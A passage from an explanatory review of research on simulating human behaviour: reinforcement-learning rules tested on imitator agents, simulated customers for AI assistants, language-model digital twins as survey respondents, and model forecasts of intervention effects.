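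Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and the three others put in both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The referee could divide it equally, giving everyone 4.4 coins, but this rule lets people profit without contributing. Dividing it by contribution gives the rich player 8 coins and the others 3.2 each, which preserves the gap between rich and poor. Dividing it by effort, meaning the share of their own coins that each player put in, gives the rich player about 2.5 coins and the others about 5 each. This narrows the gap, but the rich player gets back only half of what they put in and may stop contributing.

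The team trained simulated players to imitate people, using records of more than 4,000 participants. It assumed that a player's chance of voting for a rule depended on how much the rule paid relative to that player's own coins. It then used reinforcement learning, over about 10 million simulated games, to find the rule that would win the most votes against sharing by effort, which had won a simulated tournament among ordinary rules. The resulting rule also broadly rewards effort, but it returns almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins.

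New players tried this rule and an ordinary one, then voted on which to use for the final paid rounds. The learned rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against sharing by contribution and about 54% against sharing by effort. The imitators' predictions were least informative for this last and closest vote.

| Coins per round (rich player, then each of the others) | Predicted vote for the learned rule | Actual vote |
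|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10 and 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10 and 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10 and 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 and 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The imitators predicted that the learned rule would narrowly win all 15 comparisons, which paired three ordinary rules with five distributions of coins. It won 14, but real support for it varied by 21 points. The predicted vote shares were wrong by about 5 points on average, partly by chance, since some comparisons had fewer than 150 votes. The voting formula probably contributed too, because it left out the absolute number of coins a rule paid, and real votes depended partly on that number in two of the three contests.

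To test whether human data mattered, the team trained a second rule on simulated players who learned only to maximise their own earnings. This rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who hold most of the votes. When real people played under it, the rich players soon stopped contributing, so the poorer players lost out too. Of 736 people, 57% preferred the rule based on imitators. When everyone had the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well. The imitators therefore predicted margins poorly, but they predicted well enough how rich players react when a rule takes too much from them.

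The learned rule also did better than human referees, winning 63% of players' votes. The team had trained the 61 referees, all former players, for up to an hour using the same imitators, and paid them £2 for every vote they won.

### Managing a shared pool

Each round of the investment game starts with fresh coins. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a harder problem, in which a bad decision leaves less to share later. In their game, a field holds up to 200 flowers. Each round, a manager offers flowers to four players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest. The number returned then grows by 40%. If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, the field lasts indefinitely. Any one player can earn more by keeping more, but if they all do, the field shrinks.

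The team tried each rule on 40 groups for 40 rounds. When the manager offered everyone equal shares, most groups exhausted the field, and only 5% finished with all four players still active. When it made offers in proportion to what players had last returned, 60% of the fields survived, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing, so they had nothing to return and could never become active again.

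Under a manager trained on imitators, 65% of the fields survived, just over half of them with all four players. Groups earned about 150% more than under proportional offers, and their earnings were much more equal. The manager cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the field was full.

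The imitators' games closely resembled the real ones in earnings, inequality and the survival of the field. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), gives two reasons for caution about this match. The team chose imitators that had earned a lot under sensible rules and little under random offers, not necessarily those that best predicted human moves. Also, more than 200 of the roughly 540 games the imitators learned from were played under an early prototype of the learned manager, so the manager's style was not entirely new to them.

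The team then wrote a simple rule that reproduces the learned manager's main habit. It shares a fraction w of the field equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, where R is the number of flowers left:

w = (R / 200)^22

With a full field of 200 flowers, a player who returned nothing last time still receives 50. With 190 flowers the same player receives about 15, with 180 about 4, and with 160 less than one. The imitators had never played under this rule, but they correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the learned manager.

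In a larger comparison, groups earned somewhat more under a retrained learned manager than under the simple rule, but players preferred the simple rule and thought it fairer. The team could not have learned this from the imitators, which it had trained to predict only moves, not opinions. Part of the preference may come from the instructions, which told players how the simple rule worked but only what the learned manager was meant to achieve.

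In another trial, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained manager and fell under proportional offers. This is reassuring because an effect that depended on novelty would have faded.

### Recommending who should interact with whom

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, succeeded with much cruder simulated players. Their game links 16 players in a network. A player who cooperates pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives 0.1. The group therefore does best if everyone cooperates, but each player is tempted not to. Between rounds, a planner recommends making or breaking links, and players can refuse.

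The team trained the planner on bots that followed formulas fitted to human play. A bot's chance of cooperating depends on its disposition, how many neighbours it has and how many of them cooperate. Its chance of accepting a recommendation depends only on whether the planner recommends making or breaking the link and whether the other player cooperated in the last round. The formulas don't allow for real players who may also remember who failed to cooperate with them five rounds ago, or get tired of recommendations. McKee and colleagues' main results compare planners with each other, so they show that these simplifications did little harm, but they don't measure how closely the bots matched people.

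About 70% of players cooperated at first. By the last of 15 rounds, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% in networks that never changed and risen to 77.7% under the learned planner. The planner unexpectedly moved players who didn't cooperate into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, whereas earlier researchers had tried to keep cooperators together and cut the others off. The players who didn't cooperate still earned at least as much as cooperators, so the result would have been hard to predict with a model in which people care only about money.

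The team also wrote a simple version of this strategy. It recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a non-cooperator 5% of the time in the first round, rising to 72% by the last. With 224 new players, it worked about as well as the original.

An older strategy fared worse in the same experiment. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had placed bots with hand-written instructions inside human networks. The bots changed who played with whom and raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. When McKee and colleagues gave a version of this strategy to a planner outside the network, cooperation fell to 61.2%. Both experiments used real people and similar games. If a strategy can lose its effect between two settings this close, a city should be wary of applying one developed in a game to its residents.

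### Why the imitators' errors did little harm

An imitator's errors affect the search only if they change which rule ranks first. In the investment game, they mostly changed the margin by which the best rule won. Both of Koster's teams also reduced the paradox by repeating the process, using play under early versions of a learned rule to help train the imitators for later versions. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a project that started from a random rule and alternated between collecting human votes and retraining. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

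Because of this repetition, the published trials also give little evidence of how often the method fails. In the flower game, the learned manager had already done well with people in exploratory trials before the first experiment the team reported in detail. That experiment used new players, so it is a fair test of that manager. But a city with no earlier trials to learn from shouldn't expect its first learned rule to do as well.

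Imitators also need to do more than seem human. In *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025), people could not tell individual artificial players from real ones. Groups of 6 to 11 artificial players developed much as human groups did, but with notable differences. These differences could matter even if every individual move looks plausible, because a rule for sharing resources affects the whole group.

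### Taxes for workers who imitated nobody

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to design taxes, but their simulated workers did not learn from records of people. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses, and learned by reinforcement to get the most income for the least labour, while a second program learned to set tax rates. The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one tax period to another.

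Among the simulated workers, the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with ordinary tax systems, including one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation. Zheng and colleagues then tried a learned tax, without adjusting it, on people who played the game for money through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. With these players, the learned tax only achieved a trade-off similar to the Saez tax's, but it did better on a second measure that gives more weight to the welfare of people with low incomes.

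So the learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax with real people, but it did not keep the advantage it had shown in simulation. That advantage also varied between simulations. A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports a gain over the Saez tax of more than 12% in an economy of four simulated workers and 8.6% in one of ten. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the original study's plan taxed every level of income at more than 50% and low earners at up to 80%, which few governments would consider.

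Self-interested simulated players are sometimes good enough. In the investment game, when everyone had the same number of coins, the rule learned on them was as popular as the rule learned on players that imitated people. But researchers can't know in advance when such players will be enough. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the shared-pool problem to networks in which each member also holds a local pool. Its simulated players don't imitate people, so its results need the same kind of human trial.

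### Shoppers and students

Online shopping provides an early success outside games. *Virtual-Taobao* (2018) describes a simulator of customers on Taobao, one of the largest shopping sites, built from hundreds of millions of customer records. The researchers trained policies for choosing search results on the simulated customers, then tried them on the live site. These policies could perform significantly better than those trained the traditional way, directly on past records. To stop policies from exploiting quirks of the simulator, the researchers also limited how extreme their choices could be.

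The simulator had obvious gaps. According to *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it represented products as lists of numbers rather than as specific items, and a policy's choices had no effect on what a customer did next. The live test still succeeded, probably because the simulated and real settings were so similar. The records came from customers doing the same task on the same site. A shop can also see immediately whether someone buys, and can withdraw a bad policy before it costs much.

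The results were less encouraging in teaching. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, who worked on software that teaches fractions, reported that the teaching policies that looked best with simulated students did no better than others with real ones. Unlike purchases in a shop, learning has to be inferred, and quite different models of how students learn can fit the same answers from students. A policy chosen using one of these models may therefore work only if that model is right.

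One proposal is to test each policy on several rival student models before trying it in a classroom. For example, a school with three models that fit its records equally well could use each to predict how many points a policy would add to test scores.

| Teaching policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best policy found on model 1 | +12 | +1 | −3 |
| B | +5 | +4 | +4 |

If the school uses only model 1, policy A looks more than twice as good. Results from the other two models suggest that most of its advantage depends on an assumption particular to model 1, so the school would do better to test B with real students.

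The city could do the same for its messages. It might fit one model in which households respond mainly to cost, another in which they respond to their neighbours and a third in which they mostly follow habit, then keep the messages that do reasonably well in all three. Koster and colleagues ran a limited check of this kind on their voting formula by varying how strongly payouts affected votes, and their search produced similar rules over a wide range of values.

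Agreement between models is informative only if they would make different mistakes. If all three student models leave out boredom, policy B could fail in the classroom just as badly as A. The four imitators in the flower game had the same design and the same records, so testing a rule on all four would have been a weak check.

### Simulated customers for AI assistants

Companies that build AI assistants now face this problem too, because they increasingly test assistants on customers played by a language model. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) observed that such evaluations were not grounded in data from diverse real people. Two studies in 2026 compared simulated customers with real people on tasks from τ-bench, which tests how an assistant handles customer service requests.

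Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in retail tasks. They found that changing only the language model that played the customer could change an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which might be enough to reverse the ranking of two assistants. Compared with real customers, the simulated ones made the assistant look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the scores. The simulated customers represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so a company that relied on them could easily overlook how its assistant performs for those speakers.

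*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) helps to explain the difference. It compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant. The simulated customers resembled one another more than the people did. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the assistant more favourably afterwards. The paper still recommends simulation for quick, repeatable comparisons, but calls for separate human evidence to support any claim about real users.

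Both studies used simulated customers to grade assistants. Using simulated customers to train an assistant is riskier, because the optimiser's curse then affects everything the assistant learns instead of a single choice. An assistant that practises on customers who volunteer their order number is unlikely to learn to ask for it. If those customers rarely complain, it also gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

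### From a flower field to a fishery

A learned rule that works for new players of the same game has proved robust to the imitators' errors, which is an achievement given how crude some of the imitators were. But the payoffs, the choices on the screen and the length of the game stay almost the same. A rule for a fishery or a tax system would have to work when all of these differ.

The flower manager receives an exact count of the flowers left and of what each player returned. A fisheries regulator has to estimate the stock, and crews can hide part of their catch. Fish also don't multiply at a fixed 40%, as the flowers do. Koster and colleagues tested other growth rates and field sizes, but only on the imitators, which had no records of people playing under those conditions. The stakes differ even more. A fishing crew may lose its boat if it misses three seasons, whereas a flower player who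 misses three rounds loses about 30 pence.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may also try to game a rule if they know their behaviour will train it. They add that imitators can miss sudden changes in a whole group, such as the rapid spread of telephones once enough people had one. Compliance with a fishing quota might collapse similarly once enough crews ignore it, and records from when most crews complied would give little warning.

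The researchers don't claim that their rules are ready for public policy. Koster and colleagues suggest starting in real settings where experiments are safe and data already exist, such as queues in an amusement park or incentives for contributing to an online community. The city could begin with something equally contained, perhaps the sharing of evening charging slots in a public car park. It could record how drivers behave under two or three ordinary rules, search for a better rule using imitators, try it on real drivers, and go back to the old rule the next evening if they respond badly.

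## Language models as survey respondents

Unlike the artificial players in those trials, which could play only one game, a language model can answer almost any question a city might ask its residents, including questions nobody has asked before. Researchers have been comparing such answers with those of real people since the early 2020s, and how closely the two appear to match depends heavily on the scoring method.

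### From a short description to a digital twin

*Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle and colleagues, started this line of research. The team wrote short descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and asked a language model how each would vote. According to Verasight, the model's answers matched the real votes 90% of the time. Votes are among the easiest answers to predict, however, because a voter's party usually determines their vote.

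Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), found that synthetic answers varied far less than those of real respondents to the same survey. They also found that giving the model the same prompt produced different results over three months. A city that tests its ten messages in March might therefore find a different winner in June, even though neither the messages nor the residents have changed. Brucks and Toubia had already shown in 2023 that the order and labels of the options could affect the model's answers.

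Digital twins seemed likely to restore the missing variety, because each one is based on a different real person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for building them. They paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and handling of money, which took each person almost two and a half hours over several weeks. The researchers set aside 88 questions and compiled the rest into one text per person, listing each question, its options and the person's answer. To question a twin, they gave a language model this text along with questions they had held back, and told it to respond as that person would. A program converted the reply into a survey code and compared it with the person's own answer.

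Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used interviews instead. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 US adults about their life story and their views on society, and the researchers put the transcript in the model's prompt. A transcript can help even when it doesn't contain the answer to a survey question. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

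Researchers who want to simulate a whole population usually have much less information to work with. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) drew 1,000 adults from US census records, which list age and income but not politics. They used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews to predict each adult's party, ideology and past vote. They then asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each possible answer and weighted the results to match the population. Despite the title, these are synthetic respondents rather than twins, because no real person supplied the political part of each profile.

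### What 88% accuracy means

For a question with two options, a twin's answer either matches the person's or doesn't. For a scale, Toubia and colleagues give partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to match them perfectly. Toubia and colleagues asked everyone the 88 questions again about two weeks later. By the same measure, people's second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy, while the twins scored 71.7%. The twins' relative accuracy was therefore about 88% (71.7 divided by 81.7).

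The best-known figure in the field is also relative. In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues reported a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this doesn't mean 85% of the answers were right. Synthetic respondents built only from demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale.

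Suppose the city asks 100 residents whether they would run the dishwasher after ten at night for a discount, and 65 say yes. Two weeks later, 80 of the 100 give the same answer as before. Their twins match 70 of the original answers, so the relative accuracy is 70/80, or 87.5%, even though the twins are wrong about 30 residents. A program that answered "yes" for everybody would match 65 residents, only five fewer than the twins built from the long questionnaires, and its relative accuracy would be 81%.

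Real scores shrink in the same way when compared with a simple baseline. Random guessing on Toubia and colleagues' questions scores 59.2%, because the scoring gives partial credit and the questions have few options. That is already 72% of the score for people's own consistency. The twins covered 56% of the distance between guessing and that consistency.

Relative accuracy can exceed 100%. For example, someone who says yes on 80% of occasions will repeat their previous answer only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a twin that always says yes will match them 80% of the time.

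To learn what share of residents would accept the discount, the city needs statistical realism, meaning that simulated responses closely match the averages, spread and group differences of human responses. Individual accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If all 30 errors in the example turned a no into a yes, the twins' responses would show 95% support instead of 65%. If the errors cancelled out, the total would be right even though 30 individual responses were wrong.

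### Nineteen new studies

The tests in *Twin-2K-500* used well-known experiments that may have been described in the language model's training text. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran 19 further studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, many of them new, on topics from privacy to luxury goods. They preregistered the studies, publicly recording the 164 outcomes and the basic scoring in advance. They invited the same participants back, and 1,784 took part. They then put the same questions to the participants' twins, and also tried prompts with less information.

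| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| None (random guessing) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The full profile barely improved accuracy, but it improved the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A prompt with only demographics might give 3 for both, while the twins might give 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by 1, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

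A correlation of 0.20 is still a weak basis for choosing whom to target. If the city used twins to pick the half of its households keenest on a new tariff, only about 56% of those it picked would belong to the keener half (assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve), compared with 50% if it picked at random. Park and colleagues originally reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, which is an easier test because some questions get high ratings from nearly everyone.

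The twins' average answers were also inaccurate, differing from the human average on a question by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of ten people would have roughly the same error.

The "funhouse mirrors" in the title refer to five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model with no profile than to those of the people they represented. The twins also relied on stereotypes, as their answers were even closer to those the model gave when it had only demographics. They were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They also leaned towards certain views, expressing more trust in other people, more willingness to pay tax for healthcare and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts did.

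Peng and colleagues call the remaining distortion hyper-rationality, and the earlier *Twin-2K-500* data contain examples of it. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the exact number. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine against it that kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. A health department that relied on the twins would have expected almost no one to refuse it.

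Peng and colleagues also found signs that the model was recalling published research. People tend to stay with a default, the option they get if they do nothing. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. A city that checked its twins against famous findings would trust them too much.

Switching models helped little. The team tried several, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and one that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

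### The best evidence from the makers of twins

Three members of Park's team co-founded Simile, which sells "agentic twins", and a fourth holds equity in it, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. In 2026 the team revised its paper, using Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. The revision reports raw accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey and includes a demanding baseline, the most common answer to each question.

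| Method | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given only demographic facts did hardly better than giving everyone the same answer. The twins built from the most information closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the consistency of people's own answers. They also reduced several of the distortions that Peng and colleagues had found. The spread of their answers was 87% of the human spread, up from 70% with demographics alone, and they agreed more often with the person they represented (73%) than with a simulation given no information about that person (64%).

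These twins probably did better than Peng's partly because the questions they had to answer were closer to the information in their profiles. The richest profiles included people's answers to other questions from the same survey, and attitudes to religion, family and politics tend to be correlated. A conventional statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, did just as well, at 72.6%. But the twins need no earlier answers to those questions, which matters to a city with a new proposal.

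But the richest twins, built from two-hour interviews about people's lives and values, lost their advantage when people made choices with money. In five economic games with real payments, their predictions had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The interviews did not help predict how much money people would share. A city that wants to know who will pay more for greener electricity has a similar problem. Park and colleagues write that their findings don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

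Shorter profiles were almost as accurate. Removing 80% of the interview transcript at random reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A city could perhaps interview residents for half an hour instead of two hours, as long as the interview covered the subject the city cared about.

CMOtech UK describes a preregistered study funded by another twin company, Electric Twin, in which both authors hold shares. The study found that synthetic respondents may reproduce broad patterns in human polling. It also highlighted the instability of conventional online samples, which is a fair point because a difference between a twin and a survey can come from an error in the survey.

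### Polls and elections

Independent tests of whole polls have been less favourable. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

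Morris and colleagues, working for Verasight, found that accuracy depended on the question. Their synthetic poll came within 2.1 points of real surveys on approval of President Trump, about as close as a second human poll might come. Pollsters have published thousands of results on that question for language models to learn from. The error averaged 6.6 points across 16 questions and reached 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. An earlier Verasight test of 52 questions on subjects such as health, technology and education had an average error of 14.5 points.

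The errors were also larger within groups than in the national totals. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model made each party look more evenly divided than it is. When the estimates for two groups are wrong in opposite directions, much of the error cancels out in the total. A city could likewise estimate overall support for a tariff correctly while misjudging support among both tenants and homeowners.

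Pew found exaggerated differences between groups, whereas Morris and colleagues found differences between parties that were too small. The way researchers ask for an answer may explain part of this. Suppose 60% of tenants support a tariff. If every synthetic tenant gives the single most likely answer, support comes out at 100%. If the model gives a probability for each tenant, and those probabilities are too close to 50%, support might come out at 55%. Because the direction of the error depends on the method, a city can't correct for it without checking that method against its own residents.

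Verasight forecast 14 Senate races by using GPT-6 to simulate 1,000 voters in each state. The team froze the forecasts before the vote, so the model couldn't have drawn on the results. The forecasts missed the margins by 8.3 points (root mean square), compared with 6.4 for polling averages. They picked 9 of the 14 winners, close to the polling averages' 10, but the polls also did badly that year.

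Both methods leaned too far towards the Republicans, by an average of 5.7 points for the synthetic voters and 3.8 for the polls. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the synthetic voters (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)). Much of the synthetic forecasts' disadvantage was therefore a single error repeated in every state. Such an error is easier to correct, but only if the forecaster knows its size before election day. The synthetic voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, groups that campaigns often most want to understand.

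Verasight sells human surveys, but it tried to build a strong version of the method, and the vote counts are public. The makers of commercial twins could respond by publishing their own forecasts before the next election.

### Why the answers go wrong

Training text represents some people much better than others. According to Verasight's summary, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that simulated opinions were more accurate for majority groups, particularly white Americans. Models have little text to learn from when people seldom write online or others seldom write about them.

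*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, argues that a model told to answer as a member of a group may give the answers outsiders expect from that group, and may leave out the differences among its members. For example, a synthetic pensioner might complain that a smart meter is confusing because younger writers expect pensioners to say so. The city might then simplify its leaflet when real pensioners object to the price.

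Park and colleagues' results suggest that more personal detail can weaken such stereotypes. When the profile was one paragraph the person had written, the simulation matched the demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than it matched the person. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 3.6 points more often than the prediction.

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model a polite assistant, but a survey also needs respondents who are rude, uninformed or indifferent. Peng and colleagues suspect that this training contributes to the twins' ideological leanings, and they found lower correlations on questions where one answer makes a person look good.

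*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested the statistical realism of 45 language models on 20 sets of human data, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys in more than 130 countries. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but made them worse where opinion is divided. The training helps models understand the task, but it also makes them concentrate their predictions on fewer answers. This matters for a city that wants to use models to predict its residents' views, because it is most likely to consult them on questions where they disagree.

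Finally, models don't know about events after their training text ends. The synthetic poll's large error on Venezuela concerned such events, and Morris and colleagues found that supplying live news didn't reliably help. They got better results on such questions by having the model research the topic and estimate the national answer directly, then moving every synthetic respondent part of the way towards that estimate. The results then depend more on the national forecast and less on the individual respondents.

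### What larger models may fix

*SimBench* scores a model by how much closer its predictions come to the human answers than an even split between the options would:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to humans / distance from even split to humans)

Distance here means the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. If 80% of people say yes, an even split is 30 points away. A model that predicts either 62% or 98% is 18 points away and scores 40. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and scores rose steadily with model size, so current models may well do better. Giving models more time to reason before answering did not help.

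*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scale more systematically, using 85 models that shared the Qwen3 architecture and the same source of training text but differed in size and training computing power. Models trained with more computing power were steadily better at predicting answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments and people's later answers in a long-running American study. The team then tested 35 larger models to see how general ability relates to skill at simulation.

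The gains were uneven across countries. General ability explained 60% of the differences between models in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis. The link was strongest for countries whose largest cities appeared often in the training text. Ziems and colleagues still estimate that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with about 83 times more computing power. This assumes that the error keeps falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing power. That trend must end because the error can't fall below zero, and it could slow long before then.

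Making models larger did not help them match certain human quirks, such as how people weigh risks or apply what they learned in one task to a related one. Ziems and colleagues expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the psychology experiments. On four of the five experiments most resistant to improvement, larger models had no clear advantage even after the team trained them on records of human choices, though the largest model trained this way had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team also tested models that developers had not yet trained as assistants, so the results may not apply to the products companies sell.

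Language models are likely to improve opinion polls before they can predict such quirks well. This is inconvenient for cities, because many of their interventions depend on quirks. A default tariff relies on people leaving things as they are, and a warning about wasted money relies partly on their dislike of losses. A model could accurately predict residents' opinions of both measures and still be wrong about how either would change meter readings.

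## Language models as predictors of what an intervention will do

A simulation can describe residents' opinions well and still be wrong about what a message would change, because a treatment effect is the difference between two averages. Suppose the city asks people whether they would run the washing machine at night, after showing some of them the message about their neighbours. These figures are invented:

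| | No message | Neighbour message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents who say yes | 50% | 53% | +3 points |
| Synthetic residents who say yes | 52% | 51% | −1 point |

Both synthetic averages are within 2 points of the truth, which would be good for a synthetic poll, but the errors point in opposite directions, so a message that helps appears to do harm. If the simulation had given 70% and 73%, it would have been a poor guide to opinion but exactly right about the effect. Most messages have small effects, so the accuracy of the estimated effect depends heavily on whether the errors cancel. Researchers can check whether the errors cancel only by simulating experiments that real people have also taken part in.

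### Seventy survey experiments

The most encouraging test appeared in Nature in July 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and her colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and asked how those people would answer. They then calculated the predicted effect of a message as the difference between the simulated answers with and without it.

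The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, had reported 0.85. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller test, based on one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for forecasts from the older GPT-3.5.

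GPT-4 was much better at telling stronger messages from weaker ones than at estimating how strong they were. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that it put effects at around twice their real values. If a message really adds 3 points, a forecast of 6 is as far off as a forecast of zero. Shao and colleagues calculate that GPT-4's squared errors were only 10% smaller than those of a forecaster who always predicts zero. When they rescaled each prediction using the human results of the other experiments, the reduction grew to 66%.

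Ashokkumar's team also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, experiments that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects between them. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are closer to the city's problem because a model has to distinguish between interventions with the same aim, like the city's ten messages. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a model can score well by recognising which kinds of experiment tend to produce large effects.

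Bickley reports that forecasts combining GPT-4 with people were more accurate than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among existing ones.

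Cui, Li and Zhou used language models to simulate more than 150 psychology experiments. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The boomerang effect among light users of electricity is an interaction, so the models may be less reliable when a city wants to know which households will react badly. The models also tended to exaggerate effects, and they often produced a statistically significant effect where the human experiment had found none. Reproducing most real effects is less impressive if a model finds effects almost everywhere. If seven of the city's ten messages were useless, such a model might recommend most of them.

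### When realistic answers give the wrong effect

Researchers who simulate a new intervention usually have no measured human effect to compare their results with, so they check statistical realism instead. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether realism is a reasonable substitute by measuring both realism and effect accuracy in the same simulations.

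Li and Ji used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. One intervention told people how many scientists agree about climate change, and another had them write a letter to future generations. The experiment then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task in which participants could have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji gave three language models a profile of each participant, including age, country, education, household appliances and politics, along with the text of any intervention the participant had received. Each model then predicted that participant's answers.

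For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two conventional regressions, which learn from real people's answers. All outcomes are on a scale of 100 points.

| | Average error for a person's score | Average error for a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
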